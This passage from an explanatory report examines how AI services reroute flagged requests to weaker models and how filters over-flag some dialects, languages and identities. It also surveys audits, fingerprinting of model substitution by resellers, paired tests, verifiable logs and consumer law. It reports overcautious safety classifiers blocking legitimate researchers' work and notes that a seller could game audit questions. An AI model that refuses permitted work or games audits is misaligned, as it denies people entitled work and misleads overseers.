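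OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a developer who wants to fix the flaws or an intruder who wants to exploit them. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted the classifiers. Its developer page, *Cyber Safety*, adds that the system may occasionally flag work unrelated to security. The company expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure, and it has not published how many flagged users were doing legitimate work.

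OpenAI began rerouting requests before it began notifying users. At first, only the newest test version of the Codex command-line tool told users when their requests had gone to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI promised to add the message to its other versions within days. Developers who used the API could find the name of the responding model in their logs. Others could have worked with the weaker model for a while without knowing it. OpenAI asked people who thought the rerouting was a mistake to report it through the tool's feedback command.

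A wrong flag could also affect more requests in Codex than it does in Claude. OpenAI began with account-level checks, and an affected user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the company's Trusted Access program. Suppose a developer sends 100 requests a day and a classifier wrongly flags the tenth. If the system checks each request separately, the developer gets one weaker answer. Under Claude's rule, the rest of that conversation goes to Opus unless the developer switches back. With an account-level check, the remaining 90 requests and all of the next day's could go to the weaker model. OpenAI recognized that joining the program might not suit everyone and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

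Anthropic has moved slightly in the other direction with Opus 5 and 5.5, where it is reducing false positives partly by considering "a range of account trust signals" that its help page doesn't list. This may spare established security professionals many wrong flags, but it also means that two people who send the same request may get different models, and neither can learn why from the page.

### Who can get the stronger model back

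Both companies let some users prove that they have a legitimate reason for risky requests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accepts one application per organization, whose administrators then assign places to staff. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (who earn money by reporting security flaws) can apply as individuals, but for now Anthropic offers them only the "Defense" level of access. Applicants describe their security work and commit to certain security controls. Anthropic verifies identity through an outside company, Persona, which asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

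Verified access is more restricted for people who use Claude through other companies' products. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a support thread for the code editor Cursor, a user who wanted access for defensive work learned that Enterprise teams could get it but people on individual plans could not. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, only an organization's administrators can apply, and Cursor's promise not to retain customers' data doesn't cover requests to the verified models.

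Access for biology is more restricted still. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program serves verified organizations that do internal research and development. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version of its strongest model for biology as available to vetted organizations. In the summer, the company offered discounted plans to scientists, but only to principal investigators (heads of laboratories) at academic or nonprofit institutions. Biologists and chemists on these plans still got only Opus-class models. Anthropic also gave grants for research on rare diseases and said that projects that triggered its biology classifiers might receive exemptions.

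OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Individuals can verify their identity online to use its models for risky cybersecurity work, while companies can request access for a whole team. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI." The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

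Verification therefore favors people with institutions behind them, strongly in biology and less so in cybersecurity. A reasonable argument for this is that a provider can examine the biosafety procedures and security controls of a university or drug company, and OpenAI considers both before granting access. An individual's good intentions are much harder to check, and a mistake could do the most harm in biology. But this makes access depend on a person's employer as well as their competence. An independent researcher with years of published security work gets the Defense level, while a new hire at a large firm may get more access because an administrator assigned them a place.

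Verification programs don't help people whom a classifier flags by accident. A patient with a question about a blood test would not apply to a life sciences program, so they can only report the error and use the weaker model. The classifier for frontier AI development may also flag requests from AI developers, and Anthropic's help pages on fallbacks don't describe any verification program for them.

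### Whom filters flag by mistake

The best evidence on mistaken flags comes from filters that outsiders can run themselves. Most of these screen for abuse, hate or sexual content, so their error rates don't apply to classifiers for biology or hacking. But they show how a filter can make more mistakes for some groups than for others, and three audits from 2026 compare the errors by dialect, language and identity.

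In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful standard English prompts in each of five dialects, which gave 23,080 new prompts. NSFW-T, an open filter built on an older language model, flagged 15.58% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.37% of their African American English versions and 43.75% of their Chicano English versions. A description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 for toxicity in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, above the 0.5 threshold for a flag.

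NSFW-T flagged Indian English about as often as standard English, and Jamaican English less often. To test whether the filters were merely reacting to unusual text, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. In the worst case, dialect raised the rate of flags by 28.29 points more than the typing errors did. As with the rewritten questions in the tests of dialect routing, dialect text generated by a program may be stronger than what people type. Translating the prompts back into standard English confirmed that they kept their meaning, but it did not test whether real speakers would write them.

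OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial filter included in the audit, made the opposite error of missing harmful prompts. It flagged only 0.21% of harmless prompts in standard English, but it caught just 30% of harmful ones, and fewer in dialect (about 27% in African American English and 25% in Jamaican English). The Moderation API is not the classifier that rerouted Codex users.

The dialect penalty disappeared when Kim and colleagues retrained the NSFW-T design with equal shares of all six varieties of English. Most of the gain came from showing the model enough examples of each dialect. Group DRO, the worst-group training method that Jones and colleagues used for selective classification, added little. Anthropic built new training data for its biology classifier in August, so it could probably include questions in many varieties of English.

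Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at who a text is about instead of who wrote it. They ran sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through three "guardrails", models that screen requests to a chatbot, and four filters that developers use to clean training data. The table shows the share of sentences each guardrail flagged.

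| Guardrail | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

All three guardrails, which come from developers on different continents, flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often. Llama Guard also flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

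These figures cover only sentences that at least one of the four training-data filters had flagged, which is why the rates are so high. The sentences also differ in more than the identity they mention. One of the filters, a list of sexual words, matched 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans. Many of those sentences may therefore come from pornographic sites, in which case a guardrail could have flagged them for good reason. The same may explain some of the gap between women and men.

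Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 of the sentences to see whether people would agree with the flags. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences. They would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged and 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages don't estimate how often guardrails err. The students were also deciding whether to remove text from training data, which has different stakes from letting a chatbot answer.

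### When both errors hit the same language

A filter can flag too many of a group's messages and still miss harm directed at that group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) attributes both errors to filters reacting to how a message looks instead of what it does. A filter that has learned to associate certain words with abuse will flag people who use them affectionately or in protest, and pass a hateful sentence that avoids them.

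They tested five open systems in eleven languages on public sets of hateful and harmless messages that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. The harmless messages resemble hateful ones, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. The hateful ones contain no slurs or explicit insults. Each language has 882 to 973 harmless messages and 138 to 145 hateful ones. The slower models were tested on at least 418 of the harmless messages in each language. The table gives results in four of the languages for two guard models and a simple list of offensive words. The Hindi messages are in the Latin alphabet, as much informal Hindi online is.

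| Language | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| German | 65.4% | 5.5% | 31.0% | 15.9% | 30.6% | 83.4% |
| Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Hindi | 56.7% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.0% | 100% |

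PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language. It also missed 15.9% of hateful Arabic messages, almost three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the same system can silence people and also fail to protect them. Native speakers told the hateful Arabic messages from the harmless ones with 86% accuracy, so the test wasn't impossible.

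The claim about silencing has weaker support than the claim about protection. PolyGuard flagged more than half of the harmless messages in every language, and by the paper's calculation the differences between languages are no larger than chance would produce. Arabic may therefore rank first by luck. The data do support the claim that Arabic speakers get much weaker protection than most others without being over-flagged any less.

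An audit that counted only false positives would have wrongly found that the filters worked best in Hindi. The word list flagged no harmless Hindi messages, but it also missed all the hateful ones, because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the messages. Both guard models in the table also flagged Hindi least often and gave it the least protection.

The gap between languages widened as the models improved. Sabadin and colleagues used AUC, the ranking score from the cascade experiment, to measure how well each system separated hateful messages from harmless ones. Between the smallest version of Qwen3Guard and the 8B version, average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81 across nine of the languages. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely above chance.

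All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells software for detecting harmful behavior, so they stand to gain if people accept that word-based filters fail. But they tested none of its products, and they released their data and code. The guard models are also designed to screen requests to chatbots, and using them for a different task may have inflated their errors.

If a biology classifier that sends flagged requests to a weaker model reads Arabic poorly, Arabic speakers with harmless questions could get that model more often than English speakers do. The dangerous requests it misses would threaten everyone, not Arabic speakers in particular, so the provider has a strong reason of its own to catch them. But if the provider makes the classifier more sensitive in Arabic without better training data, it will flag even more harmless Arabic questions.

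Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives error rates by language, dialect, profession or identity in the announcements and help pages that describe these fallbacks. Anthropic at least has the data to calculate rates by language, because at launch it required 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5, partly to find false positives. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 test cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with a 20% error rate when the rest have 10%. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800 per language. People who read each language would have to judge which requests were harmless, but that is a modest job for a company of Anthropic's size. Rates by profession or dialect would be harder to obtain.

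## Auditing a router from outside and from inside

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish how often each group gets a weaker model, so outsiders have to measure it. They can show that two groups get different treatment by sending requests and studying the replies. Only the company can see why the system chose a model or find out what the other model would have answered.

An auditor first has to know which model answered. Many services name it, but the name can be hard to find. In one case, testers had to search Claude Code's logs to tell Fable's answers from Opus's. If the service doesn't name the model, or the auditor doubts the name, the replies are the only evidence.

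### Recognizing a model by its random numbers

To check which model a service is running, an auditor can ask it for a random number many times, do the same with a trusted source, usually the developer's own API, and compare the answers. This works because each model favors certain numbers, and the favorites differ between models. Asking the model what it is doesn't work, because whoever runs the service can instruct it to give a false name.

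*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit built on this idea. IRIS tests gateways, which are companies that sell access to many developers' models through one connection. A gateway might replace the advertised model with a cheaper one on some or all requests, and IRIS estimates the share of requests affected.

The auditor first collects replies from the advertised model and from models that a gateway might substitute for it. The auditor requests short random output, such as eight digits or sixteen coin flips. A program converts each reply into 179 numbers, including how often each digit appears and how long the runs of repeated digits are. A classifier trained on these numbers estimates the probability that a reply came from each model. IRIS then sets a cut-off that the advertised model's own replies rarely cross and counts any reply beyond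 it as a "tell."

Suppose that 5% of the advertised model's replies are tells, compared with 55% of the substitute's. The auditor sends the gateway 80 requests and gets 16 tells, or 20%. The estimated share of requests that went to the substitute is

(20 − 5) / (55 − 5) = 30%

An honest gateway would have produced about four tells.

The number of requests matters more than the length of the replies, because separate requests are independent, while each digit in a reply depends on the ones before it. IRIS uses a small pilot to calculate how many requests it needs before it contacts the gateway. If the advertised model almost never produces a tell, a single one is strong evidence of substitution. If half of the substitute's replies are tells and the gateway sends it one request in ten, 59 requests give a 95% chance of at least one tell. If the gateway sends it one request in twenty, the auditor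 needs 119. When the two models' tell rates are closer together, halving the substitute's share of requests roughly quadruples the number needed.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on 17 commercial and open models with 80 requests per audit. They mixed the replies themselves, so the results show what the test can detect, not how real gateways behave. The table covers only pairs of models whose tell rates differed by at least 15 percentage points.

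| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Audits that flagged it, substitute known | Average estimated share, substitute known | Audits that flagged it, substitute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% | 61% |
| 30% | 85% | 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% | 91% |

The test works nearly as well when the classifier has never seen the substitute model, which matters because an auditor can't know every model a gateway might use. But it usually misses a gateway that diverts one request in ten. The false alarm rate averages 1.7%, yet it reached 56% for one pair of models. A stricter version of the test cut the average to below 1% and the worst case to 39%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 85% to 78% for gateways that divert 30% of requests.

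IRIS also underestimates how many requests it needs. When the audit set its own budget, with a target of catching a 30% share 90% of the time, it used 112 requests on average and caught the substitution 73% of the time. Only 18% of the pairs reached the target. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to the small calibration samples, about 33 replies each.

Of the 272 pairs, 54 failed the 15-point check, and many of these involved closely related models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. This is a serious weakness for studying routing, because providers often route between related models such as Sol and Luna.

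### A cheaper test for resellers

Detection is much easier when a seller replaces the model on every request. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test resellers with five questions that each have a fixed list of possible answers, such as letters, numbers or colors. They ask each question 50 times (250 requests in total) and compare the answers with 1,000 stored replies per question from the real model.

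A standard chi-squared test gives each question a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two sources were the same. The method combines the five p-values so that one very small value can decide the result. If four questions give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005. An average would be 0.4, which would let a reseller pass if it had learned to recognize four of the questions.

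Miao and colleagues tried their test on every ordered pair of 16 models, including pairs from the same family. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time, counting honest sellers and substitutions together. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

The test's weakness is that it detects any change in behavior, even when the model is the same. When Miao and colleagues left the model unchanged but asked for answers in a certain style or format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the audits. Giving GPT-6 Sol a persona made it fail every time. ChatGPT and the Claude apps add long hidden instructions to every conversation, so an outsider who compared them with the plain API would probably get false alarms.

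### What audits of resellers have found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 without the developers' regional restrictions. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, many by authors in China, and tested 24 model offerings from three of the services. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test. The GPT-5 offered by two of the services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

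In four of the eleven failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which does not look like cost-cutting. On endpoints whose model was known, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions, so test error alone is unlikely to explain all eleven failures.

A passed fingerprint test doesn't guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The cause is unknown. A substitute can also score close to the original model on one test and well below it on another. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent stand-in for GPT-4o mini at one reseller, scored within two points of it on graduate science questions but 11 points below it on competition mathematics.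 An auditor therefore has to grade answers as well as identify models.

Gateways differ widely in how closely their replies match those of the model requested. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, sent 55 test questions five times to each model at ten commercial gateways. Their classifier recognized 97% of replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 as coming from that model. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, four scored 92% or more, while the lowest two scored 35% and 13%. Hidden instructions could also have changed the replies, so the low scores don't mean that 65% and 87% of requests went to other models. One gateway charged 63% more than its published prices implied.

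All these results cover a short period. *KBF* (2026), which tests models on numerical facts at the edge of their knowledge, found no sign that any of the six resellers it checked had substituted another model for GPT-5.4, but a reseller that passes can still change models later.

### Why identity tests are not enough for routers

Asking a router for random digits shows only which model answers that kind of request. A router that judges difficulty would presumably send all such requests to the weaker model, and a biology classifier wouldn't flag them, so the test wouldn't show an auditor what happens to a virologist's questions. The share estimates of Miao and colleagues assume that the choice of model doesn't depend on the request, which is false for almost any router. A dishonest seller could also recognize the test questions and use the advertised model only for those, or train a cheap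 model to imitate the expensive one's characteristic outputs.

Identity tests also miss cuts in thinking time, because the model stays the same. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could estimate how much hidden reasoning an answer should have taken. They trained a small neural network on the lengths of prompts and answers from DeepSeek-R1. Its estimates came within 25% of the true amount in only 20% to 29% of cases, depending on the subject. A user of ChatGPT's Extended setting in January 2026 would have had little chance of detecting the cut this way.

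### The same request in two forms

To test whether a service treats groups differently, an auditor can send it two versions of the same request that differ only in what marks the group. The versions might be in standard English and Indian English, or in English and Swahili. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses this design to study advice from language models, changing only the user's identity. Because the auditor controls the group label, the audit works even when the service has no data on users' groups.

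Fluent speakers should write or at least check the group's versions, since a program may exaggerate the dialect. The auditor sends both versions from the same kind of account, in random order, and in separate conversations because Claude keeps a flagged conversation on the weaker model. An account-level check like the one Codex began with could also carry a flag from one test question to the next.

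For each pair, the auditor records which model answered each version. Graders then judge the quality of each answer without seeing which version it came from. The routing records help measure allocation parity, and the grades help measure outcome parity.

McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the pairs in which the two versions went to different models. If dialect made no difference, the dialect version would get the weaker model in about half of these pairs. The test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption.

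Suppose the true split is 60/40. The number of differing pairs needed to detect it is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The first product reflects the random variation in an even split, and the second reflects the variation in a 60/40 split. An exact version of the test needs slightly more pairs.

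Both requests in most pairs may go to the same model, so the auditor has to send more than 194 pairs. In Koul's test of African American English, the two requests went to different models in 39% of pairs. At that rate, the auditor needs about 490 pairs, or 980 requests. The next table gives the number of pairs for other cases.

| True split among differing pairs | Differing pairs needed | If 39% of pairs differ | If 10% differ | If 5% differ |
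|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 783 | 1,990 | 7,830 | 15,660 |
| 60/40 | 194 | 490 | 1,940 | 3,880 |
| 70/30 | 47 | 120 | 470 | 940 |

The size of the harm also changes across a row. With a 60/40 split, a net 8% of the group's requests move to the weaker model if 39% of pairs differ, but only 1% if 5% do. An auditor who would not care about a 1% shift has no reason to test 3,880 pairs.

Losses in quality are harder to detect than differences in routing because fewer answers change. In Koul's test, routing changed whether the answer was right for only about 16 of 279 questions in African American English. At that rate, detecting a 60/40 split among those changes would take about 3,400 pairs. To attribute a loss to the routing, the auditor also has to send the dialect version directly to both models, which is possible only if the service lets customers choose a model by name.

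Sending each pair several times helps to average out random variation, but it doesn't increase the number of pairs. An auditor who compares five languages with English should also use a stricter threshold, because each additional test adds a chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% threshold by five raises the requirement from 194 to about 290 differing pairs per language.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that the questions must also resemble what people really ask, or the audit will measure the wrong gap. Few outsiders have such questions for every group. The paper proposes that several auditors pool their results by exchanging summary statistics, which gives them a larger and more varied sample than any one could collect alone.

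### What the other model would have said

A company's own records are far richer than anything an outsider can collect, but as *RouterWorld* (2026) explains, a router in use gets feedback only on the model it picked. If it sends most Swahili requests to the weaker model, ordinary logs won't show how well the stronger one would have handled the same requests.

The company can fill the gap by having both models answer a small random share of requests. Users see only the answer they would have received anyway, and graders compare the two without knowing which model wrote which. Hossen and colleagues had this kind of data for their cascade because both models answered every test question, but the company's data would come from real requests.

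In the first section's example, the stronger model costs 25 times as much as the weaker one and receives 30% of requests. Answering 1% of requests with both models would raise the total cost of running them by only about 2%. This doesn't include the graders' time, which could easily cost more.

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 requests from one group. Only the stronger model is right on 150 of them, and only the weaker model is right on 50, so the stronger model's advantage is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. If the company had instead sent 500 random requests to each model, the margin would have been about 5.9 points, and some users would have received a randomly chosen model.

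A 1% sample may include very few requests from a small group. If Swahili speakers send 5,000 requests a month, only 50 get a second answer. The company can instead sample 20% of Swahili requests and give each a smaller weight in the overall average, but it must still choose at random within each group. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) shows that a router learns more from limited feedback when it selects informative prompts, but prompts selected that way are no longer a representative sample of users' requests.

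Double answering works best for single replies. In a longer conversation, the user responds to the answer they saw, so later turns provide little evidence about the other model. Double answering is also delicate for safety fallbacks, because the stronger model would have to answer requests that a classifier had flagged as dangerous. The company could keep those answers inside a secure system, and they would be the most direct evidence of what wrongly flagged biologists lose when they are sent to the weaker model.

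### Reasons on record, and groups named in advance

For every request, a company should log the model that answered, the thinking time, the version of the router and the reason the system chose that model. The reason might be a difficulty score and the threshold it fell below, a safety flag and its category, the user's plan, or an exhausted allowance. Without the reason, a company that finds that Hindi speakers get the weaker model more often can't tell whether to adjust the router, the classifier or the subscription price.

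The company should decide which groups to report before it sees the results. If it compares 20 groups that all get identical service, testing each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A company that chooses afterward could also leave out groups that look bad.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* follows this practice in a study of routing among eight small models. It fixes categories in advance, reports accuracy and how often each model was used in each category, and checks whether saving money sends any category disproportionately to a weaker model. The categories are kinds of task, but the same procedure would work for users grouped by language or plan. The study also sets aside half the questions and uses them only once, for the final test.

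Its results show that reusing a sample can make an estimate look more precise than it is. On one set of science questions, an ordinary 95% confidence interval put the possible gain from perfect routing between 6.6 and 13.6 points. The researchers had used the same questions to pick the best single model, and an interval that allows for this runs from 1.6 to 18.1 points. A company has the same problem if it uses one sample both to find its worst-served group and to measure that group's loss.

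### Logs that users can check

An outsider has little reason to trust a log that the company can rewrite. Sun and colleagues propose that providers commit to their records cryptographically, using a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes completely if anyone alters the data. Suppose a provider records that a safety classifier sent a user's request to the weaker model, and gives the user the hash of that record the same day. If the provider later changes the record to show that the user had run out of allowance, the record will no longer match the hash.

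Hashes can be combined in a tree, so that one published code covers millions of records and the provider can disclose one without revealing the rest. The proposal has three layers: the provider runs the service, it commits to records of the models, tools and hidden reasoning it used, and an independent auditor checks those records when a user asks. Users could dispute a bill or a downgrade without seeing the provider's trade secrets.

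Sun and colleagues proposed the design in a position paper and did not build or test it. The design needs the provider's cooperation, and a hash shows only that a record hasn't changed since the provider made it, so a provider that records the wrong model from the start will pass the check. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar loophole in billing, where a provider could pad the reasoning with filler before committing to it.

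*IMMACULATE* (2026) addresses the false entry. The provider publishes a hash of the model it claims to run and temporarily stores some of the numbers produced while answering. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer, receives the answers, then reveals its identity and demands proof. The provider can't prepare a special answer because it doesn't know which customers are auditors until it has answered. Checking every answer this way would be impractical because, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026), cryptographic proofs that hide the model's contents take minutes of computing per request for large models.

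Such a proof establishes that the claimed model wrote the answer, but not that the router or classifier had a good reason to choose that model. A provider could commit to the router as well, and an auditor could then rerun it on a disputed request to see whether it makes the same choice. A router that behaves exactly as recorded can still be unfair, so the paired audit is needed alongside verifiable logs.

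### Groups that nobody recorded

The company can easily report on plans and languages, but it would usually have to guess people's dialects and professions from what they write.

Wrong guesses about which group users belong to can distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have a true accuracy gap of 10 points and the guess is right 80% of the time for both. Each guessed group then contains 20% of the other, and the measured gap shrinks to 6 points. Detecting 6 points takes nearly three times as many requests as detecting 10. If the guess is more often wrong for the people who get the worst service, the distortion could be larger and harder to predict. Even language is an unreliable sign of someone's group, since a Hindi speaker who writes to the service in English counts as an English speaker.

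Octadion and colleagues' warning against storing inferred labels applies to audits as much as to routers. A company can instead ask volunteers for their dialect or occupation, keep the answers apart from their accounts, and publish only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. Volunteers may not be typical of their group, but the labels they give are more reliable than a classifier's guesses. Double answering adds a privacy risk because graders read real people's messages. The company should first remove names and other identifying details or ask for consent.

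Outsiders avoid most of this by recruiting speakers and professionals to write the test requests. They are therefore better placed to compare dialects, learners and professions, while the company is better placed to compare languages and plans.

### Routers that change every week

A router may change before an audit of it is finished. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes one designed to keep updating itself from feedback after its initial training, and providers can adjust thresholds and classifiers at any time. An auditor who sends 49 pairs a week for ten weeks gets 490 pairs, but they may come from ten different versions of the router. It is better to prepare all the pairs first, send them within a day or two, and repeat the audit after each known change. The auditor should keep some of the questions secret, because a provider that has seen them can tune its router to them.

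Frequent router changes are less of a problem for an audit inside the company. A router that decides from the request alone takes little computing to run, so engineers can test a new version on last month's logged requests and see which groups would move to the weaker model before releasing it. For requests that both models answered, they can also calculate each group's new routed accuracy without calling either model again. They can reuse those answers after each router update until the company replaces one of the models.

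## What the law requires when a service switches models

An audit can show that a service gives some people a weaker model more often than it does others. Whether that breaks the law depends on what the company promised, whom the switching disadvantages and where the customer lives. Congress, the EU and the UK Parliament have not passed laws specifically on model switching, so general rules on sales and discrimination apply.

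Rahima, an invented customer whose first language is Bangla, writes to an AI service in English. She pays 20 dollars, euros or pounds a month, depending on where she lives, and selects the strongest model. Because her sentences are short, the router classifies her request as easy and sends it to a weaker model, and the service doesn't tell her.

### What a model menu promises

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that covers most businesses. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably, on a point that affects their choices. The company does not have to intend to mislead anyone, and the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers. A menu that names the strongest model comes close to an express claim that this model will answer. Any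 user whose choice the service overrode would have the same complaint, whether or not they are a native speaker.

The ban on unfair practices fits Rahima's case less well. An unfair practice must cause a substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. She can't avoid a switch she doesn't know about, but one weaker answer is a small injury, and the provider would argue that routing keeps prices down. The FTC can add up small injuries to many people, so the harm would have to be widespread to count as substantial.

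Only the FTC can enforce this law, so Rahima would have to sue under state law or for breach of contract. The closest guide is Kahn v. Anthropic, a proposed class action in California about usage limits. Anthropic sold its $100 and $200 Max plans as giving 5 and 20 times more usage than the Pro plan, which costs $17 to $20. Those multiples applied to each five-hour session but not to the weekly limit. By the plaintiffs' calculation for one model, the $200 plan gave six times Pro's weekly usage for at least ten times the price.

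On November 6, 2026, the judge let part of the case go ahead, reasoning that customers who pay by the month could take "20x more usage" to mean usage per month (Tse, 2026, *Order on Motion to Dismiss*). Anthropic pointed to an explanation elsewhere on its website, but the judge replied that it was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). A provider that mentioned model switching only in a help article would be open to the same criticism.

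According to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*, Anthropic argued that the plaintiffs were ignoring what its promises stated. Rahima's provider could similarly argue that a menu records a preference and guarantees nothing, but that argument is weak if the menu presents the choice without qualification. The provider could also argue that customers don't care which model answers. However, the *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026) alleges that people shopping for a language model typically look for the best quality, and the higher price of stronger models suggests that providers also think customers care about quality.

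The ruling has limits as a precedent. Tse had to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the order doesn't establish that Anthropic misled anyone. Tse dismissed the claims under two other California laws, with permission to amend them, and, according to Constantin, rejected the argument that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period. Kahn's claim under California's consumer statute also failed for now, because he hadn't shown that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. If Rahima used the service for freelance translation, she would face the same obstacle.

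### Complaints and investigations so far

Nobody appears to have obtained a ruling or settlement about model switching itself as of early December 2026. The closest complaint is against Perplexity, which sells an AI search service. According to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026), a proposed class action filed in June alleges that the company sharply reduced access to its Deep Research feature on the $20 Pro plan and rerouted queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* adds that the two plaintiffs accuse the company of cutting services partway through fixed-term subscriptions. The rerouting claim is very close to Rahima's.

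Another suit concerns a service that got worse without changing models. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes a complaint by Isabelo Pascual that Anthropic charged full price while backend problems weakened the reasoning of its programming tool. A ruling for Pascual could help users who select a long thinking time and get a shorter one, as happened in ChatGPT in early 2026.

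The FTC sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Model switching is not among the reported subjects. The demands for marketing materials could cover claims about which model subscribers get, but there is no evidence that the agency is pursuing that question. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

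State investigations of OpenAI are similarly broad. Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* lists advertising, user retention, health data and the treatment of minors among the subjects of a New York subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Model switching does not appear in the reported subjects of New York's subpoena or in the general purpose of Alabama's.

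### Changing a service during the contract

EU consumer law is more specific. Since January 2022, national rules under the 2019 Digital Content Directive have covered consumers who pay for a digital service. They also cover many free users, because the directive treats providing personal data much like payment unless the company uses the data only to provide the service or meet legal duties. They generally don't cover business use.

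The service must match the description in the contract and have the quality that consumers can reasonably expect, given the company's public statements. A company can fall short of those expectations only if the customer expressly and separately accepts the particular shortfall when signing up. A general clause that "we may use different models" would probably not be enough. For a continuing service like Rahima's, the company must also prove that the service met the contract, which it could hardly do without records of which model answered.

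The directive separately restricts changes to a service during the contract. If the provider introduced the router after Rahima subscribed, it would have to meet these conditions:

- The contract must permit the change and give a valid reason for it. The directive's preamble mentions a new technical environment, a growing number of users and other important operational reasons.
- The change must not cost the customer anything extra.
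- The company must tell the customer about the change clearly.
- If the change harms the customer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The notice must explain the right to cancel.

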